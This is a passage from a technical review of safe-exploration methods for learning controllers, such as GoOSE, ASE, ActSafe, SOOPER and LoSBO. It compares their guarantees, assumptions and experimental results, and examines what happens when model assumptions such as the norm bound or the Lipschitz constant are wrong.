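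Other recent controllers protect against model errors without directing exploration towards a goal. *A robust and adaptive MPC formulation for Gaussian process models* (2025) plans with high-probability error bounds on the dynamics and updates the model with data collected during operation. *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics* (2025) draws finitely many possible models from the Gaussian process and looks for one sequence of controls that satisfies the constraints under all of them. SageDynX combines this kind of planning with the optimistic and pessimistic goals of SageMPC.

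## What happens when the outcomes of actions are random or unknown?

GoOSE and SageMPC both require an exact model of where each action leads. Without one, a learner can plan a path through places certified as safe and still end up outside them.

Suppose a robot has certified positions 8 to 16 on the track as safe, but its wheels slip. The action "right" moves it one position nine times out of ten and two positions otherwise. From position 15, this action usually takes the robot to position 16, which is safe, but one time in ten it takes the robot to position 17, which is unsafe. The learner therefore has to certify each action at each position, allowing for every possible outcome.

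Small risks add up over many steps, so the learner needs a safe action in every state it might reach. Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter (2021), in *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies*, call a set of state-action pairs closed if, for every pair in the set, every possible next state also has an action in the set. A learner that starts in a closed set of safe pairs and uses only those actions stays safe forever, whichever outcomes occur.

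If the learner doesn't know the odds, it also has to find out which outcomes are possible. An outcome with a probability of 10% has a 99% chance of showing up within 44 trials. But no number of trials can rule out an outcome that might be arbitrarily rare, and the trials could be unsafe.

### Slippery ground with known odds

Shinde and colleagues extended GoOSE to random outcomes in their method, Safe Stochastic Explorer. The learner knows the probability of each outcome, and only the safety constraint q is unknown. On a grid, the method certifies a place if it meets three conditions:

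- **Safety.** The confidence bounds certify the place itself.
- **Return.** From there, the robot can keep choosing actions that have some chance of bringing it closer to the certified set and no chance of taking it outside the places that also meet these first two conditions.
- **Arrival.** The robot can get there from the certified set by actions whose every possible outcome meets the first two conditions.

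Some chance of getting back is enough, because the robot can try again. If each attempt succeeds 10% of the time and every failure leaves the robot somewhere safe to try again, it has a 99% chance of returning within 44 attempts and is certain to return eventually.

The rest works as in GoOSE, with the same three conditions applied to the optimistic safe set.

Shinde and colleagues don't prove a new theorem about completeness or running time, but the arguments from earlier sections show what carries over:

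| GoOSE's guarantee | On a grid | In continuous space |
|---|---|---|
| Safety at every step | kept, if the odds are right | approximate |
| A safe way back | kept, but the time it takes is random | dropped |
| Finite number of measurements | kept, because the learner measures only wide intervals | not shown |
| Every goal certified or dropped | not guaranteed, because of the mismatch in ε described earlier | not guaranteed |

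Safety becomes approximate in continuous space because the method assumes normally distributed noise. This noise could in principle carry the robot anywhere, so every action has some chance of an unsafe outcome. The learner instead estimates the average and spread of q over the places where the robot might land, and treats the result as a normal distribution. The return condition was too hard to check in continuous space, so the robot can get stuck.

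An optional setting also lowers the multiplier on the confidence bounds by 1% whenever the learner runs out of targets, down to a minimum of 1.45. Each reduction weakens the safety guarantee just when the learner has no safe way to make progress.

The continuous version did not match the grid version's perfect record. Shinde and colleagues ran each method 425 times on the same eight landscapes:

| Method | Reached the goal | Entered an unsafe place |
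|---|---|---|
| GoOSE | 41.8% | 49.8% |
| GoOSE, falling multiplier | 48.2% | 51.3% |
| Safe Stochastic Explorer | 70.4% | 6.8% |
| Safe Stochastic Explorer, falling multiplier | 88.5% | 9.9% |

They put the remaining failures down mainly to poorly chosen settings of the Gaussian process.

They also simulated a robot arm that had to push through identical-looking containers of different weights without tipping any too far. In 55 trials, the arm reached the other side 82% of the time and tipped a container too far in 3.6%. When the learner assumed slightly more randomness, it never tipped a container too far, but its success rate fell to 76%. A version that ignored randomness succeeded in 36% of trials and tipped a container too far in 51%.

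### Learning unknown outcomes by analogy

Roderick and colleagues consider the harder case where the learner doesn't know the odds of each outcome. Their example is a tightrope walker who practises on a rope a few feet off the ground before crossing between two tall buildings. The walker can't safely experiment on the high rope, but the same step should have the same effect on both ropes.

The world has finitely many states and actions. The learner knows the reward for each action, and a negative reward means danger. The learner still has a lot to learn, because an action that looks harmless can lead to a state where every action is dangerous, like that of a tightrope walker who has lost their balance but not yet hit the ground.

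An analogy pairs action a in state s with action ã in state s̃, and pairs each outcome s′ of the first with an outcome α(s′) of the second. The designer supplies a number Δ such that

Σ |P(s′ | s, a) − P(α(s′) | s̃, ã)| ≤ Δ,

where the sum runs over all outcomes s′. If the two ropes behave identically, Δ is 0. If practice has determined the probabilities for the low rope with a total error of at most e, the learner knows those for the high rope with an error of at most e + Δ.

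To certify an action, the learner has to know which outcomes are impossible. Roderick and colleagues therefore assume that every possible outcome has a probability of at least τ, a known value. If an outcome's estimated probability is zero and the total error is below τ, that outcome can't happen. Their algorithm, Analogous Safe-state Exploration (ASE), uses a stricter limit and requires an error below τ/2. It then keeps only actions that the learner can reach and return from safely, and removes any that might lead to a state without a certified action.

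This can take a lot of practice. With 100 states, τ = 0.1, Δ = 0.02 and a failure probability of one in a million for each action, the paper's formula requires about 185,000 trials of the practice action. The number is so high because the formula bounds the error in the whole distribution. About 220 trials would be enough just to see every outcome that has at least a 10% chance on the real rope.

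### Practising only for the route ahead

ASE uses the goal to decide what to practise:

1. Work out the best plan under the most favourable probabilities that fit the data.
2. If the learner has certified every action that this plan might use, follow the plan.
3. Otherwise, find the first uncertified actions on the planned route. If their outcomes are too uncertain, list the safe actions that are analogous to them. If their outcomes are already clear, do the same for the actions that could come next, because the learner also needs a way back.
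4. Practise the listed actions, update the certified set and plan again.
5. If no practice could help, mark those first actions as unsafe and look for another route.

GoOSE learns about an uncertified place by measuring near it, whereas ASE can practise somewhere far away. It also needs stronger assumptions:

- The learner starts with a closed set of safe actions and can travel between any two states in it.
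- The learner can also travel between any two states in the full safe set, which contains everything from which a safe return is possible.
- Travel doesn't take too long. The learner can get to any state in such a set within a moderate number of steps with a probability of at least one half. This rules out places where the robot is more likely to be pushed back than to advance. (The paper also gives an even-odds random walk as an exception, but that needs only about n² steps to cover a distance of n.)
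- The learner knows τ.
- For every safe action at the edge of the certified set, there is a way back on which each action not yet certified has a close analogue, with Δ at most τ/4, inside the certified set.

The last assumption is the most demanding. The guarantees of Sui and colleagues and of GoOSE cover only what the learner can reach by safe measurements, so they hold even if the learner gets stuck. ASE's guarantee is relative to the best policy in the full safe set, so Roderick and colleagues have to assume that the learner never gets stuck. The assumption also justifies step 5, because it implies that an action is outside the full safe set if no practice can certify it.

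Under these assumptions, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner never takes a dangerous action, however long it runs. The theorem also limits the number of steps at which its behaviour is more than ε worse than the best safe policy. Ignoring constants, this limit is

H·m·|S|·|A|·ln(1/δ) / (ε(1 − γ)),

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, H is a travel and planning time, m is the number of trials per action, and γ is here the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. With 100 states, four actions and H = 10, m is at least a million, and the whole bound is over 4 billion steps.

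As with GoOSE, the theory doesn't show that directing exploration toward a goal saves samples. Roderick and colleagues write that their bound "does not capture the benefits of our guided exploration techniques", and they rely on experiments to show those benefits.

Each method had five trials on a grid of five islands surrounded by danger and on a simple platform game. ASE never reached an unsafe state in either. Three standard methods without safety rules reached between 83 and 5,016 unsafe states on average, even though they could use the same analogies. ASE also took far fewer poor steps than the other safe methods. One of these was a version of ASE that expanded the safe set in all directions, so comparing the two shows the effect of the goal fairly directly.

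### Exploring for safety first, and stopping early

Wachi and Sui (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, again assume that actions have known, fixed outcomes, but the learner knows neither the safety constraint nor the reward. The learner must also collect as much reward as possible over time, so it can be worth passing through low-reward states to reach states with high enough rewards.

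Wachi and Sui's method, SNO-MDP, has the same two stages as StageOpt. The first stage can take so long that the robot loses a lot of reward, so they added a rule for ending it early.

Under this rule, the learner plans for an imaginary world in which every certified place gives its lowest plausible reward and every other place in the optimistic safe set gives its highest. If the best plan in that world stays inside the certified area from every certified starting place, more exploration for safety can't help, and the first stage ends. Prajapat and colleagues use the same comparison of worst and best cases to decide when a robot can stop looking for a better destination, but here it applies to rewards collected along the way.

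For example, suppose each reward counts 10% less than the one a step earlier, and every certified place gives a reward of at least 0.8 per step. Staying put is then worth at least 8 in total. A place outside may give 1 per step forever, but the robot has to cross places that give 0.1 to get there. Leaving could be worth 8.29 if it has to cross two of them, so the learner keeps exploring. If it has to cross four, leaving is worth at most 6.91, and the learner stops.

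Wachi and Sui tested the rule on real Martian terrain, with a 40-by-30 grid, a slope limit of 25° and randomly generated rewards. The scores are fractions of the reward that a rover with perfect knowledge would collect:

| Method | Reward |
|---|---|
| SNO-MDP with a looser stopping rule | 0.81 |
| SNO-MDP with early stopping | 0.78 |
| SEO, the 2018 method by Wachi and colleagues | 0.59 |
| SNO-MDP without early stopping | 0.49 |
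| SafeMDP | 0.34 |

No method took an unsafe action. Without early stopping, the two-stage method did worse than SEO, which isn't guaranteed to find a near-optimal plan. The looser stopping rule accounts for how likely each uncertified place is to be safe. It stops sooner but no longer guarantees a near-optimal plan.

Stopping early weakens the guarantee on the resulting plan's quality but doesn't affect the safety guarantee. Wachi and Sui's margin of error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of steps in the first stage, so stopping after 100 steps gives a margin ten times as wide as stopping after 10,000. The proof seems to assume that the learner's uncertainty about the reward falls everywhere at this rate, although the rover observes rewards only near its route.

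### ActSafe: what is proved and what is only tested

In *ACTSAFE* (2024), As, Sukhija and colleagues extended the two-stage approach to machines that move through continuous space under unknown rules with random disturbances. Their method, ActSafe, certifies whole policies, which are rules that choose an action in every state.

ActSafe also uses a weaker definition of safety. A policy is safe if its expected total cost over an episode is at most a limit d. If a collision has a cost of 1 and d is 0.1, a policy that collides once in every ten episodes counts as safe. That rate may be acceptable when a robot bumps into furniture, but not when a treatment harms a patient.

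The learner starts with at least one safe policy and keeps a set of models of the machine that fit the data. It certifies a new policy only if that policy is close enough to an already certified one that would stay well within the safety limit even under the worst of these models. For a fixed number of episodes, the learner ignores the reward and runs the certified policy likely to reach the states and actions about which it is most uncertain. It then looks for the certified policy with the highest reward.

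The main theorem covers an idealised version of ActSafe with a Gaussian process model. With probability at least 1 − δ, every episode uses a policy within the cost limit, and after enough episodes the learner finds a policy within ε of the best one it could have certified in H rounds of expansion. The required number of episodes is finite but very large. It grows with the sixth power of the episode length, so doubling the length multiplies that factor by 64.

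As and colleagues acknowledge that this version is difficult to implement. Their practical version certifies a policy only if its own worst-case cost is within the limit. With a Gaussian process, it ran for ten episodes on a simulated pendulum and a cart with a pole and never incurred a safety cost, whereas a version that treated its best estimate of the dynamics as correct did.

For tasks where a robot sees only camera images, several neural networks replaced the Gaussian process, and disagreement between them served as the measure of uncertainty. No theorem guarantees that the true dynamics lie within the range of these networks' predictions. The learner had a warm-up of 200,000 steps with no penalty for unsafe behaviour, because a network with random starting weights cannot usefully predict what is safe. After that, over ten runs per task, it broke the safety limits much less than earlier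 methods did, but in some cases earned slightly less reward.

The separate exploration stage was most useful when rewards were rare. On three navigation tasks with no intermediate rewards on the way to the goal, ActSafe did far better than a learner that pursued reward from the start. A learner that almost never sees a reward can't use rewards to guide its exploration, so it may lose little by first exploring without regard to the goal.

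### Pursuing the task from the first episode

Newer methods combine a safety proof with exploration directed at the task. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* criticises ActSafe because it may perform poorly throughout its first stage. The paper's method, SOOPER, starts with a cautious policy known to be safe, perhaps from a simulator or old data, and switches to that policy when necessary.

Before each action, the learner adds the cost of the episode so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking that action and then following the cautious policy. If the total is within the limit, the learner may take the action, even if the cautious policy would avoid it. Otherwise, the cautious policy takes over. For example, if a robot has a limit of 10 and has already used 4, it may take an action with an estimate of 5 but not one with an estimate of 7.

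The learner plans in a simulation where an episode ends as soon as the cautious policy would take over. It then receives only a low estimate of the reward the cautious policy would have earned from there. This encourages it to look for better behaviour that doesn't trigger the takeover.

The paper proves that every episode stays within the limit on expected cost with probability at least 1 − δ. It also bounds the total reward lost over all episodes, whereas ActSafe's theorem covers only the final policy. But the proof needs a large penalty for uncertainty. With four state variables, a discount factor of 0.99, a noise level of 0.1, a confidence multiplier of 3 and costs of at most 1 per step, the penalty is about 8,900 times the uncertainty. An uncertainty of 0.001 at a single step would then use up most of a limit of 10. SOOPER outperformed earlier methods on standard benchmarks and worked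 on a real robot. However, these tests used neural networks, so the theorem doesn't directly cover them.

SOOPER and ActSafe reset after each episode, but SageDynX, from *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, doesn't need resets. Each of its plans must stay within the known safety limits and end in a known safe region under every model that fits the data and every disturbance up to a known size. At least one of these models must also predict that the plan will reach an informative state.

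The learner gains information whether or not the real machine follows that model. It gets the measurement it wanted if the machine ends up where predicted, and otherwise the difference shows where the model was wrong. The paper uses this argument to prove that learning finishes in finite time, although the disturbances set a lower limit on the learner's tolerance.

The paper also gives a lower bound on the number of measurements needed to learn the dynamics. For the squared exponential kernel, the number the algorithm needs matches this bound up to logarithmic factors. The bound is for learning the dynamics in general, so it doesn't show how many measurements the learner can skip for a particular task.

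### When the learner is allowed to fail

Some machines can fail without serious consequences, and much simpler exploration may then be enough. In *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints*, Massiani, Heim and Trimpe (2021) start with an ordinary controller that sometimes selects an action that leads to failure. Their learner adds a constraint, and the machine takes the permitted action closest to the one the controller selected.

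The constraint doesn't have to be right about every action. Suppose the controller proposes a thrust of 0.55 in a state where anything above 0.5 eventually leads to failure. The best safe action is 0.5. The constraint must permit it and forbid everything above 0.5 up to 0.6, because those unsafe actions are at least as close to 0.55. It may wrongly permit 0.7 or forbid 0.3, because both are farther from 0.55 than 0.5 is, so the machine would never choose them. Massiani and colleagues use the term "critical set" for the unsafe actions that the constraint must exclude. They prove that excluding these actions is necessary and sufficient, provided that the constraint permits the best safe actions.

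A greedy learner explores in the right place just by following its controller. If the constraint wrongly permits a critical action, the machine will try something unsafe and fail, and the learner can then correct the constraint. A learner that must never fail can't rely on such failures, so it must start with a cautious estimate and deliberately expand it.

In a simulation of a simple hovering craft, the learner took 196 samples over 20 episodes and failed four times, the last in episode 15. Its final actions differed from the best safe ones by an average of 2% of the control range, even though it missed 43% of the safe state-action pairs. The result depends on keeping the same controller, because a new one has a different critical set. When the researchers used a controller that chose actions at random, every unsafe action became critical, and the learner missed only 9% of the safe pairs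 after 197 samples.

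## Do the guarantees hold when the model's assumptions are wrong?

The guarantees don't hold when the model's assumptions are wrong. The theorems for SafeOpt, StageOpt, GoOSE and SageMPC all depend on the norm bound B, which goes into the multiplier β, and the Lipschitz rule also requires a correct L. If B or L is too small, a learner can follow its algorithm exactly and still certify something unsafe.

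Most experiments don't meet these conditions. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler and colleagues write that, as far as they know, every earlier implementation of SafeOpt and its variants set β by a rule of thumb, such as a constant 2, 3 or 4. This voids the guarantee, although the methods may still work well in practice.

### How far the experiments are from the proofs

The GoOSE experiments set β to 3 and did not use L. Prajapat and colleagues also used 3 for SageMPC, but took its square root, so their limits were only about 1.7 standard deviations from the estimate. If the model is right, the true value at a given option has a 0.13% chance of falling below a lower limit set at 3 standard deviations, and about a 4% chance at 1.7. These probabilities are for one option at one time, whereas the theorems require every limit to hold at every time.

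The theorems' β is always at least the norm of q. We can estimate this norm for GoOSE's optimisation tests because Turchetta and colleagues drew their functions from a Gaussian process. The squared norm of a random draw on N options averages N, so the norm is typically about 14 on their line of 200 points and 25 on their grid of 625. Limits that satisfied the theorem would therefore be wider than the ones in the experiments, by a factor of roughly five on the line and eight on the grid.

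A smaller multiplier is easier to justify when the function is a random draw from the model, because a Bayesian guarantee doesn't need B. But that guarantee depends on the real function resembling such a draw. Both groups used simulated functions that resembled such draws, so their tests show little about what happens when the model is wrong.

### What happens with a multiplier of 2

Fiedler and colleagues first tested the bounds without running a safe learner. They generated 100 functions with a norm of 10 and drew 10,000 noisy data sets for each. They gave the Gaussian process the correct kernel and set β to 2. In 27% of the runs, the function left the bounds somewhere. The standard deviation of this failure rate across functions was 39 percentage points, close to the maximum for that average, so the bounds must have failed most of the time for some functions and rarely for others.

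They then ran SafeOpt for 20 iterations, again with 100 functions of norm 10 and 10,000 runs per function. One version used β = 2, and the others calculated β from an assumed norm with a permitted failure probability of 1%. The last column of the table shows how good the final choice was, from 0% at the safety threshold to 100% at the function's maximum.

| Method | Never started exploring | Runs with an unsafe trial | Same, for the worst function | Final performance |
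|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 1.9% | 4.0% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, assumed norm 2.5 (too low) | 3.2% | 0.9% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, assumed norm 10 (correct) | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| SafeOpt, assumed norm 20 (too high) | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 76.7% |
| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0% | 0% | 90.9% |

In the row for an assumed norm of 2.5, 0.9% of runs over all functions were unsafe, which is within the permitted 1%. For the worst function, 13.4% were unsafe. A worst-case guarantee has to hold for that function too, so the guarantee is broken even though the average is within the limit. An engineer with one machine can't know in advance whether it is like the worst function or the average one.

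With the correct norm, none of the million runs was unsafe, but almost a third never got started because the valid bounds were so wide that the learner couldn't certify anything useful from its seed. Doubling the assumed norm more than doubled the share that never started.

The version of SafeOpt with a properly calculated multiplier is called Real-β-SafeOpt. Its formula comes from a 2013 thesis by Abbasi-Yadkori and can be written as

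β = B + (R/s)·√(2(J + ln(1/δ))), where J = ½·ln det(I + K/s²).

J is the information that the learner's own measurements have given about q. Chowdhury and Gopalan's formula instead uses the information capacity γ, which is larger and harder to calculate. The first term of the new formula is still B, so a learner that assumes a norm of 10 has to set its limits at least 10 standard deviations from the estimate, however informative its data are.

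The guarantees also depend on the kernel. Fiedler and colleagues tested Real-β-SafeOpt with the correct norm but a length scale four times too long, which amounts to assuming that function values stay similar over much greater distances than they do. The paper reports unsafe trials in 12.57% of all runs but in only 943 of 10,000 runs (9.43%) for the worst function. These figures can't both be right, because the worst function's rate can't be lower than the overall rate, but either is far above 1%. Using the wrong type of kernel with the right length scale made almost no difference.

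According to *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, badly chosen model settings also caused safety violations in earlier work, and many groups now fix these settings before they start. This keeps the settings from drifting during a run, but it isn't clear how to choose them for a truly unknown function.

### Why engineers can't supply the norm bound

Real-β-SafeOpt solves the problem of β only if the user knows B, the upper bound on the target function's RKHS norm. In their 2025 paper on the consequences for control, Fiedler and colleagues call this norm "impossible to reliably bound" with the prior knowledge engineers currently have.

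Mathematicians understand the norm well. For many kernels, it is a weighted sum or integral over the function's frequencies that heavily penalizes rapid variation. But engineers don't usually know the frequency content of a function that maps, for example, controller settings to the largest position error. Fiedler and colleagues know of no realistic case where anyone has used such knowledge to derive a value for B.

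Data alone can't provide the number either. Finitely many exact values of q give a lower limit on its norm, which is the norm of the smoothest function through those values, but no upper limit, because q could vary arbitrarily between the measured options.

A very cautious guess of the norm does not solve the problem, as the runs with an assumed norm of 20 show, and it is also hard to tell what counts as cautious. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system whose state is multiplied by a number a at every step. Over 100,000 steps, a disturbance shrinks to almost nothing if a = 0.9999 but grows about 22,000-fold if a = 1.0001. A tiny change in one setting can therefore change the outcome enormously, and this tends to happen at the edge of the safe region, where the bounds matter most.

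In safe learning, β can't be tuned by trial and error, the usual method for an unknown setting, because the tuning trials would already have to be safe.

### LoSBO: certifying without the model

Fiedler and colleagues' own solution is Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO), which certifies options without using the Gaussian process. It needs a Lipschitz constant L and a noise limit E, the largest error that any single reading can have. After a reading y at option z, it certifies every option x with

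y − E − L·d(x,z) ≥ 0.

This is the usual certification rule with y − E in place of the model's lower limit l(z). The noise is at most E, so q(z) is at least y − E. If L and E are correct, LoSBO never tries anything unsafe, and the guarantee has no failure probability δ.

LoSBO still uses the Gaussian process to choose which certified option to measure. A bad model can make the search inefficient but not unsafe, so the user can change β or the kernel during a run. In the tests above, LoSBO had the best final performance with β = 2, the same value that caused unsafe trials in SafeOpt.

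LoSBO lacks SafeOpt's proof of completeness. That proof relies on the model's lower limits rising as the learner takes more readings, but LoSBO doesn't use those limits to certify anything. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO can fail to explore properly in some unusual cases, though they never saw this happen.

A loose noise limit can cause such a failure. Position 10 on the track has q = 1, and L = 0.5. Suppose the noise never exceeds 0.1, but a cautious engineer sets the limit E to 0.7. The highest possible reading is 1.1. Subtracting E leaves 0.4, but certifying position 11 requires 0.5, so the learner stays at position 10 forever. Taking more readings doesn't help, because LoSBO's rule uses each one separately instead of averaging them.

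GoOSE would again be complete, though for a coarser tolerance, if the learner also took its upper limits from the readings. After a single reading y, q(z) is known to lie between y − E and y + E, an interval of width 2E. If the tolerance ε is at least 2E, the earlier argument for GoOSE therefore holds with at most one measurement of each reachable option. With E = 0.1 and ε = 0.2 on the track, that is at most 15 measurements. All of GoOSE's guarantees would then depend only on L and E, but the learner could miss safe options that it could have certified with more precise knowledge of q.

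### Are a Lipschitz constant and a noise limit easier to know?

L and the noise limit are easier to interpret. L is the most the outcome can change when a setting changes by one unit, which engineers are used to thinking about. Fiedler and colleagues suggest deriving it from physical knowledge or a detailed simulation, and leave practitioners to judge case by case whether the result is reliable. A noise limit can come from knowledge of the sensor, although many standard noise models, including the normal distribution, have no limit.

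Tokmak and colleagues are less convinced, writing that estimating L is about as hard as estimating the norm. König and colleagues also describe L as unknown in practice. The growing disturbance example is as much a problem for L as for B, because L also has to cover the sudden drop at the edge of the safe region. Methods for estimating L from data need measurements that are already safe.

LoSBO had a perfect safety record in the tests, but it also had correct information throughout, so the tests don't show what happens when L is too small. Fiedler and colleagues calculated L from the test function itself and added 10%. They set E to twice the true noise limit to avoid false alarms, because a noisy reading at a barely safe option can look like a violation and trigger an emergency stop.

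L seems the better assumption when engineers understand a machine's physics, because they can at least argue about whether a proposed value is plausible. With a medical treatment or a complicated controller, there may be no more basis for choosing a value of L than a value of B.

### Estimating the norm from data

Tokmak and colleagues keep the norm but estimate it during the run. Since data alone can't give an upper limit, they add an assumption about what the unknown function is like. At each iteration, their method does the following:

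1. It generates 1,000 random functions that agree with the readings so far, up to noise, and vary freely elsewhere.
2. It calculates the norm of each one.
3. It discards some of the largest norms as outliers and uses the largest remaining one as B. A neural network's estimate can raise this value but plays no part in the guarantee.

The number of outliers the method may discard depends on the guarantee the user wants. In the experiments, B had to be large enough with 90% probability, and the theorem allowed the method to discard a little under 80 of the 1,000 norms. Combined with δ = 0.01 for the noise, this gives a probability of at least 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%, that the whole run is safe, compared with 99% for SafeOpt with a known norm and the same δ. The 89% bound holds only with 99% confidence, because the random functions may be unrepresentative.

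The new assumption is that the norm of the true function comes from the same distribution as the norms of the random functions. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that this is essentially the Bayesian setting, because the designer's choice of random functions acts as a prior belief about q. The guarantee no longer covers every function with a norm below some limit.

In a test on 200 functions, the method underestimated the norm only twice, well within the permitted 10%. But the test was fairly easy, because the true norms ranged from 1 to 10, while a random function generated with the paper's settings has a norm of about 13 before any data constrain it.

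The comparison with a guessed norm is more persuasive. On a function with a norm of 5, SafeOpt was unsafe when it assumed a norm of 1 and didn't find the best option in the time available when it assumed 25. The new method stayed safe and found the best option. It also tuned two controller settings on a real rotary pendulum over 30 iterations without an unsafe trial. These experiments used a refinement that estimates separate norms for small regions around the measured options. A local norm often permits faster exploration because a function can be smooth where the learner is working and irregular elsewhere.

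### Replacing the noise assumption

The standard formulas for β also assume that large errors are at least as rare as under a normal distribution with a given spread. Radar readings and network delays can break this assumption. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* assumes instead that the designer can draw random samples from the noise distribution. The algorithm draws many samples and uses the largest as a limit on the noise in the next reading. The number of samples determines how reliable the limit is.

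This allows for noise that has frequent extreme values or depends on the option. If the noise depends on the option, the designer has to know how noisy readings will be at untried options. The method still needs the exact norm of q, so it doesn't address the problem with B.

The new limits also have a drawback. The formula for β adds up the noise limits of all t readings as if every error could be as large as its limit, so β grows with √t. For an option measured t times, the standard deviation shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, which cancels that growth, so the confidence bounds stay at least one noise limit away from the estimate on each side. By this calculation, repeated readings of one option can't bring the width below about twice the noise limit, the same floor as for single readings in LoSBO. Exploration may never reach a tolerance smaller than this, and the proof that it finishes would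 then not apply.

### Sampling whole functions

*Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) removes the norm. The designer describes q as a weighted sum of chosen basis functions, with random weights from a chosen distribution. The algorithm generates many such functions that fit the data, and their lowest and highest values at each option become the lower and upper limits.

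For 1,000 options, the basic theorem requires 21,338 sampled functions for the limits to contain q with 90% probability, at 99.9% confidence. In the paper's example, only 41 of these functions touched the limits anywhere. A second theorem uses this fact to let sampling stop after 1,877 samples in total, and most of the resulting limits are also tighter. The basis functions may contain jumps, which the usual Gaussian process models can't easily represent.

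In exchange, the algorithm needs a stronger assumption about q and gives a weaker guarantee. The true function must be a random draw from the designer's model, both before the data arrive and after the algorithm has adjusted the samples to fit the data. The second part is a separate assumption because the adjustment isn't the standard Bayesian one. The safety theorem covers each iteration separately. With a 10% risk per iteration, the permitted risks over the 20 iterations of the paper's pendulum experiment add up to 200%, so the theorem gives no guarantee for the run as a whole. No trial in that experiment was unsafe. The paper leaves the effect of a wrong model to future work.

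| Method | Assumption removed | What replaces it | Safety guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoSBO | norm bound B | a correct L and noise limit E | certain, for the whole run |
| Norm estimation | known B | the true norm resembles those of the random functions | about 89% for the whole run, at the paper's settings |
| Sampled noise | large errors are very rare | the designer can simulate the noise, and still knows the norm | high probability, for the whole run |
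| Sampled functions | norm bound B | q is a random draw from the designer's model | high probability, for each iteration |

### Letting errors set the multiplier

Another approach allows for errors in the model by raising β whenever an unsafe trial shows it was too small. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) guarantees that the share of unsafe trials stays below a rate α that the user chooses. The algorithm sets β from a running score that rises after every unsafe trial and falls a little after every safe one, with higher scores giving a larger β. Once the score reaches 1, β becomes infinite, and only the seed set remains certified until the score falls again.

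This approach works without a correct norm or kernel, but the learner must be able to detect its failures and survive them. In one of the paper's simulations, the algorithm overtook SafeOpt after 13 iterations and got within 2.5% of the best value in 20, but with a permitted failure rate of 30%, which few operators of dangerous machines would accept.

*Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (Avery, da Silva and Jensen, 2026) applies the idea to clinical trials, where a new treatment must not be much worse than the standard one. Its example allows the limit to be broken in 1% of cases. At that rate, the 564 gripping trials with the tetraplegic patient could have included five unsafe ones. This rate may be reasonable if "unsafe" means slightly higher blood pressure, but not if it means lasting injury.

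### Does a wrong model harm directed exploration more?

The track example shows why the guarantees could either hold or fail when an assumption is wrong. Suppose the designer sets L to 0.25, half its true value. After four measurements at position 10, the learner certifies positions 6 to 14, which are all safe. After four more at position 14, it certifies every position up to 18, although 17 and 18 are unsafe.

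A full explorer that always measures the rightmost position in its certified set goes to 18 next, which is unsafe. A directed learner whose goal is position 15 stops there and never enters the unsafe positions, because it can reach its goal without measuring at the edge of its certified set. Full expansion keeps measuring at that edge, where a small error in the bounds is most likely to cause an unsafe trial.

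But the directed learner's records still list 17 and 18 as certified. If the oracle proposes 17 a month later, the learner will go there without taking another measurement. By then, the full explorer has taken a reading at 18 that fell outside its bounds, so its operator knows that something is wrong. If full expansion takes place under supervision before the machine enters service, that may be a better time to discover the error.

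Either learner could have found the error safely, because position 16 is safe and q falls by 1 between 14 and 16, twice as much as the assumed L allows. A learner that takes more readings inside the safe region is more likely to find such contradictions, if it checks for them. Directed exploration saves measurements by skipping places like position 16. It may therefore also lead to looser norm estimates in a method like that of Tokmak and colleagues, where the estimates get tighter as readings become denser.

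GoOSE applies its certification rule repeatedly between readings. This is harmless when the bounds are valid, but a single wrong lower limit can start a chain that certifies many unsafe options before the next reading. SafeMDP extends its certified set one step at a time, so it has more chances to detect the error.

No published experiment seems to run both directed and full exploration with the same wrong model. The closest results are GoOSE's failures on the simulated rotating drive without the task parameter and on slippery ground, but neither test included an undirected method.

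A good test would be to run StageOpt and GoOSE on the 100 functions of Fiedler and colleagues with an assumed norm of 2.5 and count the unsafe trials, first for a single goal and then for a long series of goals. Until someone does this, the argument remains tentative. Directed exploration is probably less exposed to a wrong model when it has one goal well inside the safe region. That advantage should shrink as the number of goals grows, and it may disappear if the best option lies at the safety limit.
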